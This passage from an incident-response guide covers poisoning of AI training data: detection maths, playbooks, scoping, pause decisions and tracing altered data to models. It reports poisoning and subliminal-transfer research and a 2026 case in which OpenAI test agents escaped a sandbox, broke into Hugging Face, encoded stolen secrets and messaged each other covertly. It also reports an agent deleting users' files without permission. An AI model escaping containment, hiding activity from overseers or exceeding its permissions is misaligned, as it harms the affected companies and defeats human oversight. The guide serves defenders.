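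Commercial security software has rules for some of these signals. Palo Alto Networks' *Unusual AI dataset modification* describes an alert for unusual changes to an AI dataset by a cloud account. The company's *Suspicious AI Dataset Label Modification* describes another for label changes by an account that doesn't normally work with labels. Both alerts have a 30-day training period and depend on audit logs from AWS, Azure or Google Cloud. They probably have little data to analyse if the customer never turned on file-level logging.

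Both alerts have a default severity of "Low". The first drops to "Informational" when the change comes from an internal network address, which a dishonest employee would usually use. The low default is reasonable for a rule that has to suit every customer, since most unusual edits are harmless, but a busy security team may not open a low-severity alert for days. A developer should raise the severity for folders that hold preference ratings, fine-tuning examples and reinforcement learning tests. Even then, neither rule would be likely to catch rater-217, because editing ratings was normal for that account.

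The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that ordinary security monitoring may never detect data poisoning, because poisoning doesn't necessarily involve malware, a stolen credential or a network intrusion.

Alerts that are weak individually can reveal an intrusion when considered together. In July 2026, AI agents that had escaped from a test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face and read some of its internal datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model separated real alerts from routine noise, and several alerts taken together revealed the intrusion. The agents had been moving through the company's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

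### Why scanning the data is not enough

When people suspect poisoning, a detector run over the whole dataset may miss it, because an attacker needs very few documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of every size in its experiments, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Today's leading models are much larger, so the number may not apply to them exactly.

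If a dataset of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, a detector that catches 95% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones will find about 238 of the 250. It will also flag about a million clean documents, so only about one flag in 4,200 will be correct. At a minute per document, one person working full-time would need about eight years to check every flag.

Suppose the change log shows that the suspect account touched only 40,000 documents, and that all 250 are among them. The same detector still finds about 238, but it wrongly flags only about 40 others. Six in seven flags are correct, and one person can check them all in an afternoon. The responder could also skip the detector and set aside all 40,000 documents, which make up 0.004% of the dataset. That would remove the dozen that the detector misses as well.

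In general, if there are *N* documents, *m* of them poisoned, and the detector has a catch rate *s* and a false-flag rate *f*, the share of correct flags is

*sm* / (*sm* + *f*(*N* − *m*)).

During an incident, a responder can do little to change *s* or *f*, but a good change log makes *N* far smaller. Without one, the detector would have to flag fewer than one in four million clean documents for even half its flags to be correct. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) makes the same point about documents a model looks up while answering: when attacks are rare, false alerts outnumber true ones unless the false-flag rate is extremely low. Narrowing the search with the log fails if the attacker also used a second account or altered the pages before the developer downloaded them.

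A 95% catch rate is also optimistic. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language model judging quality on 100 poisoned examples mixed into 5,040 clean ones from a set of maths problems. Most configurations found none of the 100, because the poisoned examples looked like ordinary questions and answers.

A common filter flags text with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model predicts poorly. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested this filter on three tasks, with a threshold that flagged at most 5% of clean inputs. The filter caught 2.8% of the poisoned inputs on one task and none on the other two. The poisoned text was easier to predict than the clean text. On two of the tasks, a random poisoned input had higher perplexity than a random clean one less than 10% of the time, so a filter for unusually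 *predictable* text would have worked well there. But a defender doesn't know in advance whether poisoned text will be more or less predictable than clean text, and an attacker who learns which kind the filter flags can adjust.

The quality filters that developers already run on web text don't help much either. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found that published sets of poisoned data passed these filters about as often as their clean counterparts, with differences of at most 6.4 percentage points. One filter passed 42.6% of the text from Poison Fountain, a source of deliberately corrupted text for AI crawlers, but only 11.2% of real English web pages.

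Results improve when the defender already has a few confirmed examples. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, compare every image in a dataset with 20 clean and two poisoned images that an expert has checked, and remove any that look more like the poisoned pair. On a standard set of 50,000 small images, 500 of them poisoned, the method found at least 480 of the poisoned images on average in every test of attacks that use no trigger, but 35% to 51% of the images it removed were clean. On a harder set, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images. In tests of four backdoor attacks, the trigger still worked 13% to 46% of the time after cleaning.

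SAGE wrongly removed roughly 0.5% to 1% of the clean images in the first set. At the same rate, it would discard five to ten million clean documents out of a billion, so it too works best after the logs have narrowed the search. It also gives responders a strong reason to save the altered files, because the first few poisoned examples are the best means of finding the rest.

AI agents can read documentation and compare sources, but they may still fail to flag manipulated data. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) planted a doctored dataset on each of five topics where AI agents could find it. They then gave research questions on those topics to three agents, running on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents flagged the manipulation in 6% of 450 runs, and in about half of the runs they reported the false finding without any caveat.

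In a second experiment, the researchers told some of the agents to audit where each dataset came from by looking for papers that cite it, comparing it with related data and checking for statistical anomalies, among other steps. Detection rose to 77%, and no attack fully succeeded. The most useful clues were disagreement with related datasets and simple anomalies such as impossible values. These agents were fetching data to analyse, not to train on, and newer models may do better unprompted. Still, a responder who uses an agent to review suspect data should give it the manifest, the change log and a list of specific checks, because an agent asked only whether the data looks sound is likely to miss a lot.

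### What the CoSAI playbook leaves out

The Coalition for Secure AI has a playbook for training data poisoning, written in a format that security software can run. In the first of its two working steps, a program scans the dataset for distribution shifts or anomalous labels, with a default anomaly threshold of 0.85. In the second, a person compares the results with known poisoning patterns and must "confirm poisoning likelihood". The playbook then ends, whatever the reviewer concludes, with no steps for containment, notification or recovery.

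CoSAI labels its poisoning playbook a detection playbook, and a company that adopted it as it stands would have a good chance of confirming an attack but no instructions for what to do next. CoSAI's sample playbook for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model, also covers the response. Depending on the source, its steps are to isolate the user's session or take the agent offline, then alert the security team and log the incident.

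CoSAI's general workflow calls for making forensic copies before containment, including copies of the model's parameters, and for keeping a chain of custody, which is a written record of who has held each piece of evidence. Later steps include removing poisoned data, returning to a secure version of the model, restoring service in phases, and notifying users and regulators. Its containment measures mostly suit models in use. Emergency prompt filters and limits on requests don't stop someone who is still editing a dataset.

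In the framework's table of roles, the incident commander, who runs the response, is accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline, while an AI engineer does the technical work. Legal staff are accountable for communications with outsiders. The table doesn't cover freezing a dataset or pausing a training run, so a developer should add both and name the person responsible for each.

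### The first hours, step by step

Each of the following steps needs an owner and a deputy, whom the company should choose in advance.

1. The incident commander declares the incident. Whoever sees the signal should call the commander without waiting for proof, since a false alarm costs only a few hours. The commander starts a written timeline and moves the discussion to a channel that the intruder can't read. In the July break-in, the agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's own messaging platform, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).
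2. A forensic lead from the security team copies the evidence before anyone cleans anything. This means the altered files, their earlier versions, the relevant checkpoints and the contents of any suspect machine. The lead hashes each copy and notes who made it and when. It is better to disconnect a suspect machine from the network than to switch it off, because switching it off erases its memory.
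3. The dataset's owner freezes writes. The owner makes the dataset and its working copies read-only, stops the pipelines that feed it, and suspends any clean-up rule that deletes old versions. If changes are still coming in, this step comes before copying.
4. A log custodian from outside the data team protects the logs. The custodian exports them to a separate account with write-once storage, checks that logging is still on, and extends the retention period before old entries expire.
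5. The administrator of the company's accounts revokes credentials. This covers passwords, access keys and open sessions, which can outlast a change of password. It also covers any keys that were in the data itself. Revocation tells an intruder that someone has noticed, so the log export should already be under way.
6. A lawyer starts the legal clocks. The lawyer records when the signal arrived, when a person first read it and when the commander declared the incident, because some reporting deadlines run from the moment the company becomes aware.

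A team with enough people can do steps 2 to 6 at the same time. Someone working alone should usually freeze writes first, which takes a few minutes and destroys nothing.

An incident at OpenAI shows why responders have to copy a compromised system before repairing it. On 5 July 2026, about a week before the break-in at Hugging Face, responders found that agents had taken over an internal server for distributing software. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials, according to a technical report by OpenAI. The company then rebuilt the server, which wiped the messages the agents had been leaving each other on it. The responders hadn't yet realised that those messages would be central to understanding what the agents did next, so they could easily have lost them if they had rebuilt the server without preserving its storage first.

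Reading the evidence can take longer than collecting it. Hugging Face used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because real attack commands look the same whether an attacker or an investigator submits them. It switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. A developer should choose and test such a model before it needs one. It should also run the model in an isolated environment, because CoSAI warns that attackers can target AI forensic tools too.

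### Rating reads and writes separately

The Cloud Security Alliance advises companies to add AI events to their incident categories and define severity criteria for them. One scale isn't enough for training data, because theft can harm people without affecting any model, and alteration can affect a model without harming people. The scale below is a suggestion, and a company with nobody on call at night will need longer response times.

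| Level | Reads | Writes | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outsiders could have reached data that is already public | Someone made a small unexplained change, no training run has read it, and a clean copy exists | Next working day |
| 2 | Outsiders could have reached private data, or someone copied unpublished data with no personal details or secrets in it | Someone made an unapproved change of unknown or large size, but no training run has read it | Within four hours; freeze the dataset |
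| 3 | Someone copied personal details, trade secrets or test answers | A training run has read the altered data, but the model is still internal | Within an hour, day or night; decide whether to pause the run |
| 4 | Someone copied working passwords or keys, or sensitive details about many people | A released model trained on altered data, or an intruder can still make changes | Immediately, with the full team |

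In the running example, the download of one file of ratings stays a level 2 read, provided the file contains no personal details. The write starts at level 2 on 3 March, because 1,900 flipped ratings is a large change. It rises to level 3 the next day, when a training run uses the file, and to level 4 on 2 June, when the company releases the model. Because the level can rise even though the edit itself hasn't changed, the commander should review both levels whenever the investigation finds another run or model.

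The people needed also depend on the two ratings, with privacy lawyers and whoever can cancel the stolen keys needed for a serious read, and the engineers who run the training for a serious write. If a record is missing, the right rating is the highest one the surviving evidence can't rule out.

Ratings can also go down. When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, it did not yet know whether the intrusion had affected customer data. According to the security company Elastic, Hugging Face later reported that the only customer content involved was solutions to hacking challenges in five datasets, and that it had found no evidence of tampering elsewhere. On this scale, the theft of credentials would keep the read rating at level 4, but the write rating could fall once the company had removed the intruder and checked its datasets.

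### Whether to pause a training run

Pausing a large training run is probably the most expensive decision of the first day. A pause leaves the hardware idle, which wastes the same computation that the run would otherwise waste on bad data. The common argument that pausing saves this computation is therefore wrong.

Let *C* be the hourly cost of the hardware, *h* the number of hours the check will take, and *p* the chance that the run is using altered data. Let *D* be any further damage from continuing to train on altered data. Pausing costs *hC* for certain. Continuing costs *hC* + *D* only if the data is altered, because the developer must then discard those hours of work, so the expected cost is *p*(*hC* + *D*). Pausing is cheaper when

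*p* > *hC* / (*hC* + *D*).

If *D* is zero, the right-hand side is 1 and pausing never pays. The case for pausing rests entirely on the further damage.

For example, 1,000 processors at $3 an hour each cost $72,000 over a 24-hour check. If *D* is $1 million, the developer should pause once *p*, the chance of altered data, exceeds about 7%. If other teams can use the idle machines productively for half that time, the pause wastes $36,000 and the threshold falls to about 3%. Nobody can estimate *p* to the nearest percentage point in the first hour, but a hash mismatch in a file that the run has read plainly puts it above both thresholds, while one customer's complaint about a strange answer may not.

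Training programs often overwrite old checkpoints to save space, so the last clean one may be lost during the check. Another team may start fine-tuning from an affected checkpoint, or the developer may release the model to customers to meet a deadline. The developer can prevent much of this further damage without stopping the run, by keeping every checkpoint and blocking both releases and new runs based on the model. If those measures cut *D* to $100,000, the threshold rises to about 42%, and continuing under restrictions is often the better choice.

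The data-order record may show whether the run has already read the altered data. If the program shuffles whole files and hasn't reached the suspect one, an engineer can remove that file and let the run continue. If it shuffles individual records, the altered ones are spread throughout the run. With 1,900 altered ratings among 12 million and 256 ratings per step, the run reads an altered rating about every 25 steps, so it will have read some long before anybody notices.

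Reinforcement learning calls for more caution because training reinforces any way of cheating that the model finds. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during one of the runs used to train the model mainly responsible for the July break-in, and that training then reinforced it. Each extra hour of such a run can make the problem worse, so *D* grows with *h*.

OpenAI's earlier decision not to stop a model test is instructive, although the test was not a training run. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents probing the internal network. Responders traced the activity to the test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents continued until the overloaded server failed on 4 July. OpenAI has acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a response sooner. After the break-in, it quarantined the model's parameters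 and delayed its most advanced reinforcement learning runs.

A junior engineer on a night shift will find it hard to stop such an expensive training run, so the company should decide in advance who is allowed to. A sensible rule would let anyone on call pause a run for up to four hours without asking permission. In the example above, a mistaken four-hour pause would cost $12,000.

### When the suspect may be on the response team

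Whoever altered the data may be one of the few people who know the pipeline well enough to investigate it. In August 2024, ByteDance dismissed an intern for interfering with model training. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, reported claims on Chinese social media that the damage was as high as $10 million and that the intern had attended meetings about the problem while "pretending to be clueless". ByteDance called the reported scale of the damage seriously exaggerated and said that the interference hadn't affected its large models.

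ByteDance later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), alleging malicious tampering with code in June and July. TechNode (2024) reports that the former intern has repeatedly denied involvement. The case concerns code, not data, and the story about the meetings is only a rumour, but the same thing could happen at any company.

The commander should compare the accounts in the logs with the list of responders before calling the first meeting. Anyone whose account appears in the logs, including the commander, shouldn't handle evidence, so each role needs a deputy, preferably from another department. At first, only the commander, the forensic lead, the log custodian, a lawyer and someone from personnel need to know whom the evidence points to. The forensic lead and the log custodian should secure copies of the evidence before anyone speaks to the suspect, and the administrator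 should suspend the suspect's account as that conversation starts.

The team should take these steps without presuming guilt, because someone may have stolen the suspect's login, or the suspect may have changed the data through carelessness. An early conversation can clear up an innocent case in minutes. If the suspect is the only person who understands the pipeline, the team can ask for written explanations and have someone else run every command.

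### When an AI agent had permission to be there

An AI agent usually works with credentials it was deliberately given, so the log shows an approved account doing something it was technically able to do. In May 2026, agents in training at OpenAI left each other messages using shared credentials they had for downloading software, without exploiting any vulnerability. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records reports from several developers that an agent had deleted their files and databases without permission. If those files had been training data, deleting them would have been an unauthorised alteration.

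Companies haven't settled on how to classify such events. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face break-in through its ordinary security process and disclosed it quickly, as SiliconANGLE reported. But it treated another episode, in which its agents ran a message board on a German wiki, as misalignment, meaning that a model pursues something its developer didn't intend. OpenAI acknowledged that neither it nor the industry has a standard for reporting misalignment that appears during training, testing or use. In September it was developing its own framework, according to Fortune (2026).

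For training data, a developer can avoid most of this argument by defining what each task permits. Before an agent starts, someone should write down which datasets it may read, which it may change, how many records it may change in one job and who approves the result. If an engineer tells an agent to correct the spelling in 500 fine-tuning answers and it rewrites 20,000, the alteration is unauthorised even though every request succeeded. Software can enforce the limit of 500 and raise an alert on the 501st change. If the instruction was only to "clean up the dataset", the responder has nothing to compare the log against.

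When an incident involves an agent, the administrator also has to stop every other agent that shares its credential, because another copy may carry on with the same work. The forensic lead should save the agent's instructions, its record of actions and any written reasoning. The reasoning may explain why the agent did something, but it is weaker evidence than the record of actions. Fortune reported that OpenAI's tests of its Astra model found a substantial decline in how much such reasoning can reveal about possible misbehaviour. The engineer who started the agent can explain what the task was meant to be, but shouldn't handle the evidence, since the agent may have been following that engineer's instructions exactly.

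## Finding out what was read or changed

After freezing writes and protecting the logs, the responder has to work out how far the incident went, which security teams call scoping. Scoping should produce a list of the data that was read, a list of the data that was changed, and a note of anything that couldn't be checked. Leaving a changed file off the list is the most serious mistake, because nobody will then look for the models trained on it.

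### From the time window to the gaps

The first step is to set the time window. It runs from the earliest moment the intruder could have got in, which is usually well before the first alert, until somebody has confirmed that the access no longer works. In the running example, 17 minutes passed on 3 March between the download of ratings-0412 and the upload of the altered version. Suppose a search for the same network address also finds a login on 26 February, when someone listed the folders and left, and that the account stayed open until a customer complained on 6 July. The window is then more than four months long. The investigator should convert every time to UTC, because a one-hour error can put a change on the wrong side of a snapshot.

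The investigator next lists the credentials and systems the intruder could have reached, starting with everything the first stolen credential can open, adding any further credentials found there, and repeating this until nothing new turns up. The list should separate what the intruder could have reached from what the logs show the intruder using. Replacing a key takes little effort, so it is reasonable to replace any that might have been exposed. After the July break-in, Hugging Face replaced credentials even for groups of servers that the agents hadn't directly accessed, according to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026).

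For each credential, the investigator then extracts every read and write in the window, including refused requests, since these show what the intruder was after. Copying a file straight to another cloud account may appear under a different operation name from a download, and viewing it in a web tool may not appear at all. Comparing the read log with a second source helps reveal such gaps. If the read log shows rater-217 fetching 48 MB but the network log shows 9 GB going to the same address, the read log is incomplete.

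The change log has the same weakness, because it only covers changes made through a logged route. To catch the rest, the investigator recomputes the hash of every current file, on a machine the intruder couldn't reach, and compares the results with the last signed manifest from before the window opened. Suppose the company has one from 25 February. The 4 March manifest won't work, because it already includes the flipped ratings. Hashing all 3,000 files (144 gigabytes) takes about five minutes at 500 megabytes a second. A petabyte takes about 28 hours even at 10 gigabytes a second, so a large developer should start this early.

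Many of the differences will be legitimate. Suppose 212 files have changed since February. For each one, the change log should show a series of approved edits from the February hash to the current one, with the hash after each edit matching the hash before the next. A gap in the series means that somebody changed the file without the log recording it. If 211 files pass, only ratings-0412 is left, and comparing it with its February copy reveals the 1,900 flipped ratings.

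The investigator should run the same comparison on every snapshot made during the window. An intruder could alter a file on Monday, let a script copy it into a snapshot on Tuesday and restore the original on Wednesday. The current files would then all match, but the snapshot would still contain the altered version.

Finally, the investigator marks every gap in the records. A log with no entries for a night may mean that nothing happened or that logging had stopped. One way to tell is to look for routine events, such as an hourly backup, that should have been there. For the example, the result might look like this:

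| Record | Coverage, 26 February to 6 July | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Read log for the storage bucket | Complete | Reads from a copy of the data kept elsewhere |
| Read log for the raters' web tool | None | Someone viewing or copying ratings on screen |
| Change log | Missing from 11 to 13 May | A change that somebody made and reversed in those three days |
| Network log | From 7 May only | Large transfers in the first ten weeks |

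The change log has a three-day gap, but the hash comparison would reveal any change made in those days that was still in place.

### "No evidence of alteration" and "verified unaltered"

A company can truthfully write that it found no evidence of alteration whether it searched its logs and found no suspicious edits or had no logs to search.

How much the statement is worth depends on the chance that the search would have found something. Let *q* be the probability, before the search, that the intruder altered the data, and *c* the chance that the logs would reveal an alteration if there was one. After a search that finds nothing, the probability of an alteration is

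*q*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *qc*).

If *q* is 30% and the logs would reveal an alteration nine times out of ten, finding nothing lowers the probability that the data was altered to about 4%. If they would reveal it only half the time, the probability falls to about 18%, and with no logs it stays at 30%. Nobody will know *c*, the chance that the logs would reveal an alteration, precisely. It can be much lower than the share of systems the logs cover, because a competent intruder prefers routes without logs.

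The company can write that it *verified* that nothing changed only if it has compared the files with trusted hashes. If every file matches a signed manifest from before the window, the files are the same as they were then, even if the logs are poor. The comparison covers only the files in the manifest, and it can't rule out that someone changed a file and then restored it between two snapshots.

Copying a file doesn't change it, so a company that has verified its data is unaltered still can't verify that the data is secret. The most it can say is that it found no evidence of access, which means very little without read logs.

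A company without a manifest may still be able to compare its data with an original kept by a supplier or an old backup on a disconnected drive. If it has neither, people can recheck a random sample, but this is useful only once something else has narrowed the search. A random 10,000 of the 12 million ratings would have a 79% chance of including at least one of the 1,900 flipped ones, but the checker would probably mistake it for a difference of opinion. The problem would be hard to miss in a sample of twenty ratings from ratings-0412, because nine or ten of them would be flipped.

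### What a sound finding contains

A sound finding lets a stranger repeat the work and see where it might be wrong. It gives the period, the systems covered, the method, the gaps, and how confident the investigators are and why. For the running example, it could read:

> This finding covers all 3,000 files in the ratings bucket from 26 February to 6 July (UTC). Investigators recomputed the hash of every file and compared it with the manifest signed on 25 February, then did the same for each snapshot made in between. One file, ratings-0412, contains 1,900 changed ratings that nobody approved. The change log has no entries for 11 to 13 May. Investigators are highly confident that no other file in the bucket now contains an unapproved change. They are only moderately confident that the intruder copied just one file, because the raters' web tool also displays ratings and keeps no read log.

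A sentence such as "our investigation found no evidence of wider impact" could describe almost any amount of work.

Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* labels claims as confirmed, assessed (a named source's interpretation of the evidence), unknown or corrected. Dubach also recommends describing access, modification and publication in separate sentences. This is good advice because an intruder may gain permission to change something and never use it, and a single sentence covering both facts can make the incident sound worse or better than it was.

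### How Hugging Face scoped the July 2026 intrusion

Few companies publish enough about a break-in for outsiders to judge how they determined its extent. Hugging Face did, although its account changed several times.

The agents escaped from a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, on a set of challenges called ExploitGym. They used an outside server as a base and entered Hugging Face through weaknesses in the software that processes datasets. OpenAI says much of the activity came from an unreleased research model. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to steal the solutions to the challenges.

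In its first notice, on 16 July, Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models and datasets, and described its software packages as "verified clean". The first wording is weaker, which matters to developers who train on public datasets from the site. Anyone who had downloaded a dataset before the intrusion and kept its hashes could check independently whether it had changed.

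Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI yet knew whose agents they were. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials found in OpenAI's own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) takes this account from a talk OpenAI gave in August.

Hugging Face published its detailed account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Schneier (2026) quotes its summary at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The account reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Much of the reconstruction came from the agents' own logs, which Hugging Face retrieved from the agents' outside server while stopping the intrusion and then matched against its own records. Most victims don't get an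 intruder's logs. The total counts only the actions the company recovered, so the true number may be higher.

The total of 17,600 actions is a poor measure of damage. Most of the actions failed, and about 28% took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July.

One shared credential gave the agents administrator rights over several groups of servers, as noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains. They also read a stored secret containing 136 keys, according to Dubach, although the company's controls refused 84 other operations on its stores of credentials and keys.

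The agents gained permission to change Hugging Face's source code, but the company found no unauthorised changes. This is the best-supported finding, because the company verified that its published packages matched their expected hashes.

The finding about databases is weaker. According to SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*, network restrictions kept the models out of Hugging Face's main production database, but they reached an internal database belonging to the service that handles datasets. OpenAI had first said that they breached the production database. Hugging Face found no sign that the models had written to the internal database or extracted data in bulk, but Dubach points out that the company could report this only for the servers it had examined. noze summarises the database as "read but never written", without that limit. Limits are easily lost when people repeat a finding, so they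 should be in the same sentence as the claim.

The only customer content that Hugging Face identified as accessed was in five datasets. An early version of the company's report, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, described this content as challenge solutions "stored in five datasets". On 30 July, the company changed this to five datasets whose "names and files suggest a connection" to the benchmarks ExploitGym and CyberGym. The new wording no longer states what the files contained. Neither version shows that the datasets were training data, but the company would have had to answer the same questions about a training set on the same servers.

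Hugging Face made other corrections. On 29 July, it clarified that the agents hadn't broken into Modal, whose platform hosted their outside base. One of Modal's customers had left an unsecured entry point there. Forlini (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face had "quietly" updated its post. The next day, Hugging Face added that ExploitGym's maintainers had played no part in running OpenAI's test. It also clarified that the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, with two and a half inside its own systems. Dubach doesn't count these changes against Hugging Face, because dated corrections preserve what it knew at each stage, and says the real failure would be to change the claims silently.

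More evidence appeared in September. Outside investigators found public links containing over 80,000 pieces of the agents' code, as they describe in Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched its own findings but hadn't known about that list of links. A company has an interest in finding that an intruder did little damage, so a match with material that outsiders collected is useful support for Hugging Face's findings.

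The start of the window is less certain. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack*, reports that OpenAI's agents began probing Hugging Face's accounts and infrastructure on 13 May. Despite the headline, probing isn't the same as getting in, but it would be a good reason to search the logs back to that date.

### Using AI to read the logs

Hugging Face used AI agents to read the 17,600 actions because one person working full-time, at a minute per action, would need about seven weeks. Commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused much of the work, so the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

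The model also changed what the team found. According to noze, the agents had disguised the data they were sending out, and a plain search of the logs revealed only a quarter of the secrets that the team recovered after working out the encoding.

OpenAI has since brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives it access to OpenAI's models with fewer restrictions, The Record reports. Other developers could try to arrange similar access before they need it. That access wouldn't replace a model on their own machines, though, because in this case using it would have meant sending the logs to the company whose agents were the intruders.

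Someone also has to check the model's work. Each conclusion should cite the log entries behind it, so that a person can open them. The entries the model dismisses need checking too, because a missed write does more harm than a false alarm. If a person checks 300 randomly chosen entries that the model called harmless and finds no mistakes, the error rate among such entries is probably below 1%. Among 17,000 such entries, that could still mean up to 170 missed actions. The investigator can also add a few dozen known malicious entries to a working copy of the log and count how many the model finds.

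### When nobody logged the reads

In October 2026, people could confirm only that 302.ai's open storage bucket had exposed its files. In January, the makers of the app Chat & Ask AI had reportedly fixed a similarly open database within hours of a researcher's warning. But it may have been open for a long time before that, and Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* points out that it is hard to establish afterwards whether anyone copied the data. Both cases involved users' chats, which aren't known to have been training data.

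Without read logs, a responder should assume that someone copied everything outsiders could reach at any point while the data was public. If outsiders could also write to the bucket, the responder should treat the data as altered until it matches trusted hashes. These assumptions are for deciding what to protect. The written finding should still describe an exposure with no read logs, since there is no more evidence for a theft than against one.

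Other records can narrow the assumption. Cloud providers usually charge for data that leaves their networks, so the bill gives a rough upper limit on how much outsiders could have downloaded. If a 22.7-terabyte bucket, the size of 302.ai's, sent out only 40 gigabytes while it was open, nobody downloaded all of it. But 40 gigabytes could easily hold 144,000 chat logs, so the bill can't rule out that someone downloaded all of those. It may also omit a copy made to another account in the same cloud region, because providers often don't charge for that.

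Some companies plant decoy records in their data, such as a fictitious customer with an email address that appears nowhere else. If a message arrives at that address, someone has probably taken the data. The company learns very little if no message arrives, because a thief may keep the data for years without emailing anyone.

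## Tracing altered data to the models trained on it

Scoping gives the responder a list of altered files. To find which of the models customers use were trained on those files, the responder follows the lineage record from snapshots to training runs and models. Tests on the finished models can fill only some of the gaps in that record.

### From altered files to affected models

The search should start with the hash of the altered version. A search for the file name "ratings-0412" would also return every snapshot made before 3 March, when the file was still sound, and it would miss a copy that somebody had renamed. From the hash, the responder works outwards:

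1. Search every manifest for the hash, to find the snapshots that contain the altered version.
2. Look up every training run that used one of those snapshots.
3. In each run, mark every checkpoint saved after the run first read the altered data.
4. Add every model that started from a marked checkpoint, including fine-tuned and compressed versions.
5. Add every model that trained on text, ratings or scores produced by a model already on the list.
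6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until they add nothing new.

If a script has merged or reformatted the file since, its hash will have changed, so the responder also has to search for the 1,900 flipped ratings themselves. In the running example, the result might look like this (the details are invented):

| Model | Connection to the altered file | Where the connection appears |
|---|---|---|
| support-5.1 | run-88 trained it on prefs-03-04 | Lineage record |
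| An abandoned experiment | A researcher trained it on a personal copy of the snapshot | Job history of the training machines |
| A bank's helpdesk model | The bank fine-tuned support-5.1 on its own data | Customer records of the fine-tuning service |
| support-mini | It trained on 300,000 answers written by support-5.1 | Manifest of its training data, if that names the model that wrote them |
| support-5 | None, because its training ended before 3 March | Lineage record |

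The link to support-mini is the easiest to miss. Developers often train a small, cheap model on a larger one's answers, which is called distillation. A lineage record that stores only each model's starting checkpoint won't show this link, because support-mini inherited no parameters from support-5.1.

Two experiments suggest that it is unsafe to leave such a model off the list, even if the answers it learned from look harmless. In the first, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. The researchers mixed them with 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the instruction, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the mixture. The copy then responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and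 to none that didn't.

That kind of transfer seems to require both models to start from the same parameters. But in *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) transferred a preference between two different models. They told Google's Gemma-3 to write short answers with a fondness for Catholicism, removed every answer that hinted at the subject, and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the rest. When asked for its favourites, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism 64% of the time. The rate was 66% when they filtered the data again with a judge model told exactly how the attack worked, and still 44% when they had another model reword every answer.

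In both experiments, the first model was following an instruction. Neither shows that a model poisoned through its training data would pass on a backdoor if the trigger never appeared in the prompts used for distillation. Distilled models belong on the list until this is known.

### Which checkpoints are still clean

Suppose a run has 100,000 steps and saves a checkpoint every 1,000. If someone altered the data after step 62,000, the 62 checkpoints up to that step are clean and the 38 after it are suspect, so the developer has lost at most 38% of the run. To rely on this, the responder has to match the time in the change log to the run's clock and check where the program was reading the data from. If it copied the whole dataset to local disks before starting, a later change to the original never reached the run.

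The picture is much worse if the alteration came before the start. Say that 250 altered documents were in the dataset when the program shuffled it. They fall at 250 random points and divide the run into 251 stretches, which average 100,000/251, or about 398 steps. The run therefore reads the first altered document at about step 400 on average. In general, if *m* altered documents are spread at random over *N* steps, the chance that a checkpoint at step *s* is clean is about

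(1 − *s*/*N*)^*m*.

The chance that a checkpoint is clean is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%, at step 1,000 and about 0.6% at step 2,000. Almost no checkpoint is clean, and a clean one would include only the first 1% or 2% of training. The data-order record replaces these estimates with the actual step at which altered data first entered training, but it can't make much more of the training recoverable.

In the running example, run-88 reads a flipped rating about every 25 steps, so the last clean version of the model is support-5, the one the run started from.

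### How few altered documents are enough

A responder might still hope to keep a later checkpoint, arguing that it was trained on too little altered data to matter. By step 39,000, the run with 250 altered documents has used about 98 of them, so the responder would need to know whether 98 are enough to affect the model.

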